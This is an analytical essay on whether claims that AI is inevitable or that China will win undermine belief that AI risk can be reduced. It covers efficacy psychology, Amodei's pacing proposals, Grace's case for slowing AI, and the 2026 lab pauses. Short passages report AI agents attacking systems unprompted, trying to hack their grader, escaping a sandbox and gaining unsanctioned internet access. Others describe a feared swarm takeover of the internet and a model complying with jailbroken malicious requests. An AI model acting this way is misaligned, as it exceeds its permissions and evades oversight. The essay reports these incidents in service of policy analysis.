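# Claims that AI cannot be stopped or that China will win, and belief that AI risk can be reduced

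## Three claims about AI and the belief they may weaken

Many people who build artificial intelligence, and much of the public, think that future AI systems could do great harm. Humans might lose control of them, or someone might use them for cyberattacks or to make biological weapons. Proposals for reducing the danger include safety laws, treaties, and a pause in developing frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. Some critics argue, without disputing the danger, that restraint is futile because someone will build advanced AI anyway, and that if American companies hold back, Chinese ones will not. A person who fears AI and accepts that argument may decide that nothing can be done. It is uncertain how often this happens and how far the argument is correct.

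A voter who reads that AI systems may soon escape human control might become frightened, decide she favors a pause, and start writing to her senator. If a friend then remarks that China will build AI anyway, she may never send the letter, even though she is as afraid of AI as before.

She is hypothetical, but some real people resemble her. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who expects self-driving trucks to run up and down the interstate day and night. Theusch brought up the *Terminator* films and then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." He did not mention a pause, and he did not need to be told about China to reach this view.

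Before the friend spoke, the voter believed that AI is dangerous, that a pause would reduce the danger, that governments and companies can bring about a pause, and that a letter from her would help. She needed all four beliefs to write the letter. The friend's remark did not dispute the danger, but it could have made her give up any of the other three beliefs. She may now think that an American pause protects nobody if Chinese labs build the same systems, or that Washington and Beijing will never agree to a joint pause. Or she may simply have noticed that her senator has no say in what China does.

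Psychologists use the term *response efficacy* for the belief that a given measure, such as a law or a pause, would reduce the danger once in force. *Self-efficacy* is a person's belief that they can do what others ask of them, such as writing to a legislator. *Collective efficacy* is the belief that a group, a country or a set of countries can carry out a measure together. A person can easily hold one of these beliefs without the others. For example, someone can be certain that a worldwide pause would work but also certain that it will never happen.

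Research on frightening health messages gives a reason to expect problems when people still fear a threat but have lost efficacy, the belief that they can reduce it. *Appeal to fear in health care* recounts that in 1953 the psychologists Janis and Feshbach described people who dealt with an alarming message by forgetting it, losing interest or playing down the threat. A later theory, the extended parallel process model, explains such reactions through two judgments. People first judge how severe a threat is and how likely it is to reach them. If the answer worries them enough, they judge whether they can do something that works. If they think they can, they act against the danger. If they don't, they try to manage their own fear by avoiding the subject or rejecting the message, which *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* calls fear control.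 In an example from *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving*, a driver who doubts that she can stop texting at the wheel may persuade herself that she texts safely, which reduces her fear but not the risk. Some evidence supports emphasizing efficacy over fear. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* summarizes a review of sixty years of studies in which Ruiter and colleagues concluded that messages raising efficacy promote healthy behavior better than messages that arouse fear. But experts still disagree about how well fear appeals work, as Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard (2021) acknowledge in *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*. The model also includes only response efficacy and self-efficacy, which suits vaccination or texting, where a person can act alone. Nobody can pause AI alone, so applying the model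 to AI requires adding collective efficacy, and it is a hypothesis that the health findings extend to AI.

Avoidance is also hard to recognize from outside. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old from Albuquerque whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, said of AI that "once you get that ball rolling, it progresses fast on its own," and added that the speed doesn't really bother her. A psychologist could read this as fear control, but it is at least as likely that the speed of AI never frightened her, and we can't tell which from a short interview.

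### Two calls to slow down

The voter's pause resembles a real proposal. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked that the pause be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors, and that governments impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would enforce. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), also from the institute, added that the letter was not asking for a halt to all AI research or to the use of systems already on the market. More than 31,000 people eventually signed the letter, but no such pause followed.

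Much of the letter concerns efficacy, though it never uses the word. The safety protocols are the reason to think a pause would work. The insistence on including all key actors anticipates the objection that any lab left out would carry on. For readers who doubted that a technology can be stopped, the letter lists fields that it says society had already paused: human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (which can make pathogens more dangerous) and eugenics. The letter gave ordinary readers little to do except sign it.

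On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked developers to slow down in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, but he now proposed pacing, which means slowing the rate at which models gain capabilities without halting their training. Outside evaluators would work within each company to check on its conduct, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. By the next morning, Berkowitz had reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

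Others raised doubts just as quickly. Berkowitz found it hard to imagine companies restraining themselves if they weren't sure competitors would do the same, and President Trump opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage.

### What each claim asserts

"China will build it anyway" runs together three claims that need different evidence.

The *inevitability claim* is that someone will build advanced AI whatever anyone decides. Amodei came close to it in a January 2026 essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), when he wrote that humanity is entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable." He was warning of civilization-level damage and asking for intervention, so he was calling the passage inevitable, not the damage. In the same essay, he described the conviction that doom is inevitable as "both a false and self-fulfilling belief," a line quoted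 by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. People who accept the inevitability claim can still act, for example by bargaining for a share of the proceeds. Many American politicians used to champion data centers, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. According to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), they reasoned that if companies were going to build the technology anyway, it might as well help their constituents and local unions.

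The *replacement claim* is that if one developer or country holds back, another will do the same work, so holding back changes nothing. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, summarizes the industry's talk of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans in all areas) as "if one company doesn't achieve it, another will." The institute thinks this reasoning gives governments an excuse not to act.

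The *race claim* is that slowing down gives the lead to a rival, usually China, with worse results than continuing. Amodei makes a version of this claim in his September essay when he writes that not building the technology "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers." A few paragraphs later, he proposes slowing down. The two positions are consistent because the quoted line is about not building AI at all, and Amodei thinks coordinated pacing could preserve the American lead. A person can therefore accept the race argument against one form of restraint and reject it against another.

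People often make these claims together, but the replacement claim and the race claim conflict if they are about the same outcome, because holding back cannot both change nothing and make things worse. Someone could consistently believe, for instance, that the risk of losing control of AI is the same whoever builds it, but that holding back would shift the balance of power toward China.

| Claim | Belief that a person gives up on accepting it | What the same person can still believe |
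|---|---|---|
| Inevitability | Collective efficacy: no group can carry out restraint. Self-efficacy tends to go with it, since there is no joint effort to help. | A pause would reduce the danger if it ever happened. |
| Replacement | Response efficacy, for restraint by a single developer or country. | A rule that binds every capable developer would work. |
| Race | Response efficacy, for slowing down alone; or no efficacy belief at all, if the person now puts the lead ahead of safety. | Slowing down together with the rival would be safe and worthwhile. |

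The middle column does not include the belief that AI is dangerous, which is compatible with all three claims. Fear of AI may even make the race claim more persuasive, since a technology that could overpower humanity would be alarming in a rival's hands. The AI Now Institute complains that warnings of human extinction portray AI as all-powerful and so feed the idea of an arms race that the United States must win.

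Efficacy always belongs to a particular measure, but people in an argument easily lose sight of the right-hand column and switch measures without noticing. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue, a supporter keeps proposing talks with China on a pause that both countries could enforce. The opponent keeps replying that America cannot pause unilaterally. The opponent may well be right about that, and the supporter agrees, but the opponent never addresses whether two governments could reach and keep an agreement, which is a question of collective efficacy.

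### "It would not work" and "it costs too much"

The voter could have changed her mind in two ways. Suppose she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent and thought an American pause would cut it to 5 percent. After talking to her friend, she might conclude that Chinese labs would build the same systems on the same schedule. She would then put the chance at 10 percent with or without a pause, and would have lost response efficacy, the belief that a pause would reduce the risk.

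Alternatively, she still thinks that a pause would bring the chance down to 5 percent, but she now imagines the Chinese government having the world's strongest AI and finds that worse than five extra points of risk. Her efficacy is unchanged, but her priorities have shifted, so she doesn't think the pause is worthwhile.

She drops the letter either way, and she would give the same answer to a survey question about whether she supports a pause. But different arguments might regain her support. If she thinks a pause is useless, she needs to hear why Chinese labs might also slow down, or why they could not simply carry on in place of American ones. If she thinks a pause is too harmful because it risks losing the lead, those reasons will help only insofar as they make that loss less likely, and she may also want to discuss how bad it would be. She could also hold both views, which the race claim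 makes more likely.

Survey questions about China often measure priorities. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) reports that the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to weigh stricter regulation against the possible loss of the American lead, and a majority preferred regulation. Those voters may still doubt that Congress will pass a strict law, or that one would make AI safe. The answers of those who chose the lead are even harder to interpret, since they may think regulation would sacrifice too much or merely that it is pointless.

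In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious used focus groups to test messages about AI risk on conservative and liberal men and women. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that some of the conservative men worried that if the United States regulates itself, nothing will bind China to do the same. This is nearly the same as the voter's doubt, yet most of these men supported a binding international agreement. They had lost faith in a one-sided measure, but instead of giving up they turned to a joint one, and they showed no sign of caring less about safety. Focus groups are too small to show how common this reaction is.

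People can also lose the belief that AI risk can be reduced for reasons other than the three claims. Some liberals in the same sessions expected companies to break the rules or the government to enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, wants regulation and dismisses the race claim, which she paraphrases as "Well, they're doing it, so we have to do it," but she expects nothing from either party. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable" but predicts that Amodei's embedded evaluators would fail without government enforcement. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), a polling firm recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults. When asked about a forecast of mass job losses, in a question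 that did not mention China, a minority responded with resignation and saw the losses as too far along to stop.

Discouraged people are therefore easy to find, but their existence is weak evidence that the claims discouraged them. To test this, researchers would have to compare people who have heard one of the claims with similar people who have not, and ask both groups what they think a measure to reduce AI risk would achieve, as well as whether they want it.

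## The claim that AI will be built regardless

A claim can discourage people and still be true. If someone is certain to build advanced AI whatever voters and governments do, a voter who decides not to write to her representative about it is judging her situation correctly.

Amodei, who sells AI and also fears it, called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable" in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argued that the formula for powerful AI is so simple that such systems almost emerge on their own from data and raw computation, and that there are trillions of dollars a year to make from them. If one company does not build the technology, he wrote, others will do so nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would keep going.

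In steps, the argument is:

1. The method for building advanced AI is simple and widely known.
2. Whoever succeeds can expect enormous rewards.
3. Many companies and countries are able to do it.
4. So someone will do it.

Step 4 follows only if nothing can restrain all the capable developers at once. Amodei also asserted this premise, citing the lack of any meaningful way to enforce a halt.

The argument is a version of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society* (1954) that modern people adopt the most efficient method in every field so reliably that choice no longer plays a part. Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, agreed in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) that technology often seems out of control, but blamed much of this on inattention, which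 can be corrected, at least in principle. He argued that people adopt large technical systems without asking what those systems will require of them, and later adjust their goals to fit. Other critics denied that technology has a natural course at all. Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) traced the growing precision of nuclear missiles to the lobbying and quarrels of particular engineers, officers and laboratories.

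The determinists' best evidence is that inventors often come up with the same thing independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. The list is good evidence that a single inventor is replaceable, but it doesn't show that a society is unable to decline an invention, because the people on it were trying to succeed. Karpf accepts that emerging technologies develop where the money is, but adds that regulation helps determine where that is by rewarding some uses and punishing others.

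### "Some day" and "soon"

Amodei wrote in January that AI was probably inevitable once humans invented the transistor, or perhaps even once they learned to control fire. But humans controlled fire for hundreds of thousands of years without building AI, so even if he is right, this inevitability doesn't determine when AI will be built. A legislator considering a pause needs evidence about how much the pace of AI development over the next few years depends on the efforts of particular companies.

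Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suspects that many people who think about AI risk treat any force above zero as if it were unlimited, concluding that stalling gains no time if nobody can stall AI forever, and that a regulation is worthless if it would miss some dangerous projects. She offers this as a weak guess about how people think, but it is a mistake to infer that AI can't be delayed from the claim that it can't be stopped. Death is also inevitable, and people still pay doctors to postpone it.

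### "Someone could" and "someone will"

The inevitability claim can hold even if no developer is especially reckless. Suppose ten developers could build a dangerous system, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of doing so. The chance that at least one builds it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent.

With three capable developers instead of ten, the chance that someone goes ahead falls to about 66 percent. The calculation treats their decisions as independent, but a law that binds all of them, a shortage of chips or an accident that frightens the whole industry would push them in the same direction. If all ten always decided alike, the chance would be 30 percent, the same as for a single developer.

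However, if the three developers face the same choice every year, the chance that at least one of them has gone ahead within three years is back up to 96 percent. Restraint therefore has to last, at least until the system is safe to build.

### Chips, money and staff

The method is simple in outline. A developer trains a large neural network using a lot of data and computing power. But knowing the method is of little use to someone who can't get these resources. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models, and credits the democracies' lead in it partly to American export controls. So Amodei's own company argues that governments can withhold what a rival state most needs to build AI. This is consistent with his remark about the simple formula, but it weakens the premise that many actors can build AI.

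Even leading AI companies run short of computing capacity. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had temporarily stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for its Astra model was straining its capacity. A newcomer would need the money to buy chips that OpenAI itself could not get enough of.

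Money is less of an obstacle for companies that are already ahead. According to Karpf, Anthropic was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Figures like that support the premise about rewards, but the premise also depends on an assumption about safety. Grace points out that an AI system that would probably destroy its makers is worth nothing to them, so nobody has a deep economic incentive to build it. They might still build it by mistake, because they disagree about the danger, or because they expect to profit well before any harm occurs. The premise is therefore true of systems that developers believe they can control, whether or not they are right.

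AI companies' dependence on their staff used to be a stronger check on them than it is now. Frontier research needed a small number of specialists, who could refuse or resign, as some OpenAI employees did before the September meeting that Siddiqui describes. But in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei observed that in four years models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. As AI does more of the work, a company has less need for any particular person's consent.

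Falling costs also support the inevitability claim. In a commonly cited estimate, the research group Epoch AI found that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, matching the result of a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $37 million in three years, which many more organizations could afford. A shortage of chips can therefore delay the first system of a given kind much more effectively than it can prevent others from building similar systems later.

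Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have a similar effect. A pause can't recall a model that has already been released, so it is very hard to keep that model's capabilities from spreading. But building a more capable model still takes a large amount of computing power, and somebody has to decide to use it for that.

The premise that many actors can build advanced AI is weak for the next frontier system but much stronger for any fixed level of capability ten years later. AI will probably be built some day, but it takes more evidence to show that it will arrive on the current schedule even if the few leading developers agree to slow down.

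### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The replacement claim applies the same reasoning to a single developer. Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, discusses a scientist who considers a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist thinks the work is bad but sees no point in refusing, because someone else will take the job. Glover observes that most people are reluctant to take such an excuse very seriously, but that anyone who judges actions wholly or mainly by their consequences will find it hard to refute.

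A related excuse is that one's own contribution is too small to matter. In Glover's example, a hundred bandits each steal a bowl of a hundred beans from one of a hundred villagers. Later, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers are just as hungry as before. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes, pairs the story with Glover's principle of divisibility, under which each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm even if nobody could perceive that share. An AI engineer whose work brings a dangerous system forward by one hour is in much the same position, since 8,760 people who each do that bring it forward by a year.

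The principle does not answer the argument that someone else would do the work. If another engineer would have done the same work on the same day, the first engineer has not made the system arrive any sooner. So whether an engineer speeds up the system depends largely on how certain and how quick the replacement would be.

If a leading developer declines to build a dangerous system, there might be an 80 percent chance that a rival immediately does the same work and a 20 percent chance that the system arrives a year later than it otherwise would. The expected delay is then 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 months. In this example, it is false that holding back changes nothing, even though someone else will probably do the work.

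The value of the 2.4-month delay depends on how people use the time and on who builds the system instead. If each extra month of safety work lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, the delay lowers it by 0.24 points. Abstaining then helps if the rival is about as careful as the developer, but makes things worse if the rival's carelessness adds more than 0.24 points of risk. The developer gives up a valuable product by abstaining, but if the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, a 0.24-point reduction would save about 19 million lives in expectation. If nobody uses the time for safety work, the delay may have no benefit.

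All these numbers are invented, and for a single American company the year of delay is probably an overestimate. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months instead of twelve, the expected delay falls to about eighteen days.

The chance of replacement also depends on what other developers do. If a second developer also declines, and this lowers the chance of instant replacement from 80 to 50 percent, the expected delay in the original example rises by 3.6 months to six months, so the second refusal adds more delay than the first. If every capable developer declines, nobody is left to replace them.

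One developer's refusal may also change what the others do. Glover thought that acts of moral independence reduce the social pressure on other people and encourage them to treat powerful and orthodox opinion with less reverence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example also works in the other direction, since a company that races toward superintelligence induces others to race too. If so, a leading developer that withdrew would slow its rivals a little, which the replacement claim leaves out.

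The excuse that AI will be built regardless may do harm simply by becoming popular. The Pomona College notes describe Glover's discussion of the worry that people who accepted such reasoning would use it to rationalize terrible behavior, which might give a consequentialist a reason to keep it secret. In AI, the reasoning is already far too widely known for that. If developers all expect to be replaced, they may all carry on for that reason, making the expectation partly self-fulfilling.

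Some people would refuse to work on AI even if their refusal didn't change the outcome. Glover considers a principle he takes from the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that evil may come into the world but should not come through me. An engineer who holds this principle can turn down a job while fully expecting someone else to take it. The principle is of little use to a legislator weighing a pause, because she has to care about what happens and not only about who is responsible.

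### Grace's case that progress can be slowed

In late 2022, a few months before the open letter calling for a pause, Katja Grace asked why people who feared extinction from AI so rarely considered slowing it down. She thought they applied a double standard when they dismissed coordination as too ambitious to try while attempting extraordinarily ambitious technical work to make a superhuman machine safe. In her view, the first guess about whether to try some measures for slowing AI should be a strong "probably," though she did not claim to know which would work.

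She argues that people commonly slow valuable technologies out of caution or on ethical grounds, and her examples include nuclear energy, human cloning and a great deal of medical research. She also thinks economic forces are weaker than people assume, so that even a technology with large rewards can be slow to appear when nobody is holding it back. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mold on bacteria in 1928, when bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

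Grace also disputes the idea that coordination must take the form of one vast treaty that every country is tempted to break. Almost everyone avoids eating sand without any agreement to do so, because hardly anyone would gain from eating it. If AI is dangerous enough, she argues, good information about the danger could produce much of the restraint by itself. Where the danger is less obvious, stigma might discourage researchers, or countries might separately pass similar laws for their own reasons. She also lists many smaller steps: funders can move money to safer work, laboratories can agree in advance on conditions for stopping, and governments can regulate the supply of computing power.

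Grace quotes one reply from the researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that attempts to regulate AI would fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like technology that creates jobs and cures diseases, and that these attempts would turn AI researchers into enemies. The first claim is too strong as a general rule, because medicine does both and governments regulate it heavily.

A better reply is that AI combines difficulties that mostly appear one at a time in her examples. Slowing it could cost existing industries a great deal of money, rival states would have to coordinate quickly, and advocates of slowing down can't point to the worst harms because they haven't happened yet. A country that declines to clone people, by contrast, gives up little military power. In 2022 advocates had few incidents to show a skeptical legislator, though in 2026 they have several. The examples still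 show that societies can slow a valuable technology, but not whether they can slow AI enough.

Other critics accept that AI development could be slowed but doubt that this would help. They argue that chips would keep improving during a pause in training, so capabilities might jump when training resumed. Regulation could also hinder safety research as much as the work it was meant to restrain. These objections concern response efficacy, and people can accept them without believing that AI will be built regardless.

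### How Amodei changed his position

Even in January, Amodei allowed for what he called a "slight moderation." He said democracies could hold authoritarian countries back for a few years by denying them chips and chip-making equipment, and use that lead to build AI more carefully. He didn't think the delay could last longer, because those countries would eventually make their own chips. He also complained that American policymakers had largely rejected even export controls and modest regulation. In June he compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

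By September, Amodei was writing that "We must slow the pace" of improvement in AI capabilities. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The other was his fear that this process, left unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

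His other reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, and tried to hack into the program that graded their performance. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, at a possible cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

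He also thought that extra time had become more useful. He wrote that the models of 2023 were so limited that studying their dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models about what can go wrong, so he thought an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk.

These are reasons to want a slowdown, but neither makes one easier to achieve. In January Amodei argued that restraint was infeasible because rivals would replace any company that held back and nobody could enforce a halt. The outside evaluators and agreed limits in the September plan address part of that objection, though he said that some forms of coordination among companies would need government support for legal reasons. Sam Altman's response is a little evidence that the plan could work. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece,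 2026) reproduces his statement that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, though this commits OpenAI to much less than delaying a model would.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points to a passage in the September essay in which Amodei says that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. This part of his position had not changed since January. Karpf also notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and the leader usually has less to lose from a slower race than companies trying to catch up.

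In November Amodei repeated that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable." He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. All three are mainly reasons to think a pause is undesirable, rather than infeasible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe development was impossible, so he evidently thinks his own company could stop.

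The November essay proposes laws with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Such a law would bind every frontier developer in the United States, so a company that waited would not be replaced by an American rival that didn't, but it would not bind Chinese developers.

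Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, objects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is far shorter than that, so a domestic slowdown cannot be enough. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland therefore takes competition with China as seriously as Amodei does, but still thinks a pause is feasible.

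### The pauses of 2026

During this debate, two leading companies stopped some of their work. On August 18 OpenAI announced that it was slowing down. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. According to Axios, this was a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards.

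Siddiqui reported that Altman told employees in September that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs, but that agreement could be hard to reach. OpenAI then paused alone, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its November statement *Managing frontier AI risk*.

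Anthropic delayed training without such an accident. Lotz reports that the company put off pretraining, the first and largest stage, for its next model by at least six weeks. It mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment.

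So a leading company can stop important work for weeks, at some loss to itself and without a law requiring it, and competition does not rule out every voluntary halt. But each company paused on its own schedule and left its rivals free to continue, and OpenAI might have stopped anyway to repair its security failures. Nobody has shown that these halts slowed the industry as a whole.

They may have slowed it very little. Lifland's group estimates that a six-week delay in pretraining pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland considers this a slight underestimate. If the company kept up a 14-day waiting period while AI was automating AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A period of 60 to 90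 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day offer almost absurdly small. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei was offering to slow to 50. After the November essay, he corrected the 50 to 85. Because he objects to the size of the measure, his complaint would apply even if every developer adopted it.

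OpenAI's latest proposal is meant to address replacement directly. At the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and raise them as confidence in safety improves. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of the company's post, OpenAI argues that a lab which holds back alone can lose ground, and says that its own pause set it back competitively. Under shared rules, each lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing a limit, and would know that its rivals had to do the same. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model.

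The proposal does not specify where the first limit lies or how a lab would pass the check. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to help set the limits. On December 4, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he warned in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

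## How the race with China became an argument against regulation

Since at least 2018, American executives have objected to proposed rules by saying that Chinese labs might not accept shared limits even if every American lab did. Officials who oppose slowing AI down now routinely make the same objection. Others have cited the rivalry with China to argue for bigger military budgets, for keeping advanced chips out of China, and for selling chips there.

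### From China's 2017 plan to the chip controls

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. The plan also included a schedule for AI laws and safety assessments, but Americans mostly noticed the 2030 goal. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the defense contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS warned in a sponsored *Atlantic* article of a contest at least as consequential as the space race. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, wrongly predicted that China would catch up with the United States by 2020 and overtake it by 2025.

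Some people saw early that the rivalry could help them raise money. *The New Yorker* reported that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. Transformer recounts that one official later concluded the story "was just being used as a sales pitch."

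In April 2018, Mark Zuckerberg cited competition with China to argue against regulation when senators questioned him about Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He said that American companies had to be able to innovate in areas such as facial recognition, or "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors." He was asking for light rules rather than none, since he accepted in the same answer that companies should obtain special consent for such features.

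Congress meanwhile set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired. In its 2021 final report, the commission wrote that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans." It called for more federal research money, a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending, and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. It also recommended asking Russia and China to commit to letting only humans authorize the use of nuclear weapons. The commission evidently thought the United States could compete with China and still agree with it on some limits.

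The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and companies that stood to receive the money encouraged the increase. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares data for training models, told a House subcommittee that China was far outspending the United States on AI. Scale already had a $249 million deal with the Defense Department.

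In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said a few weeks earlier that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. Transformer lists model weights among the items restricted in 2022, but the government did not restrict those until January 2025.

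Some of the people behind the chip controls had nothing to sell. Jason Matheny, for example, had researched existential risk at Oxford before he worked for Schmidt's commission and the White House. Open Philanthropy, a foundation focused partly on global catastrophes, funded two think tanks that influenced the policy, but it also had close links with the AI company Anthropic. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this.

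At this stage, officials who accepted the race claim did not necessarily oppose regulation. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government.

### The security case

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, starts with repression. Authoritarian governments have always depended on many people to watch and punish everyone else, which limits their control. Powerful AI systems "may remove that dependency." Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and mass surveillance of communications, and expects frontier AI to make such methods cheaper and far more pervasive.

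Anthropic also expects AI to shift the military balance quickly, because a government could deploy a new capability, such as better coordination of drone swarms, within weeks of a model acquiring it. Its Claude Mythos Preview model can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to break further into critical American infrastructure.

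The company also doubts that Chinese labs would be as careful as American ones. It reports that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results. When a US government center tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 model with a common jailbreaking technique, the model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. This is good evidence that criminals could misuse the Chinese model more easily, but much weaker evidence about which country's labs are more likely to lose control of an AI system.

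Anthropic thinks a close race would make safety harder everywhere, because companies would rush their releases and governments "could become reluctant" to regulate for fear of falling behind. It wants the United States to tighten chip controls and stop Chinese labs from distilling American models, which means training their own models on the outputs. It thinks the two measures together might give democracies a lead of 12 to 24 months. It expects a continuing contest, and cautions that talk of a race can wrongly suggest that one side will win for good. Anthropic's version of the argument supports some regulation, because a lead would give democracies time to be careful.

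Amodei had made a similar case in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed that a coalition of democracies build powerful AI quickly, deny its adversaries chips, and use AI to gain military superiority. The coalition would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy.

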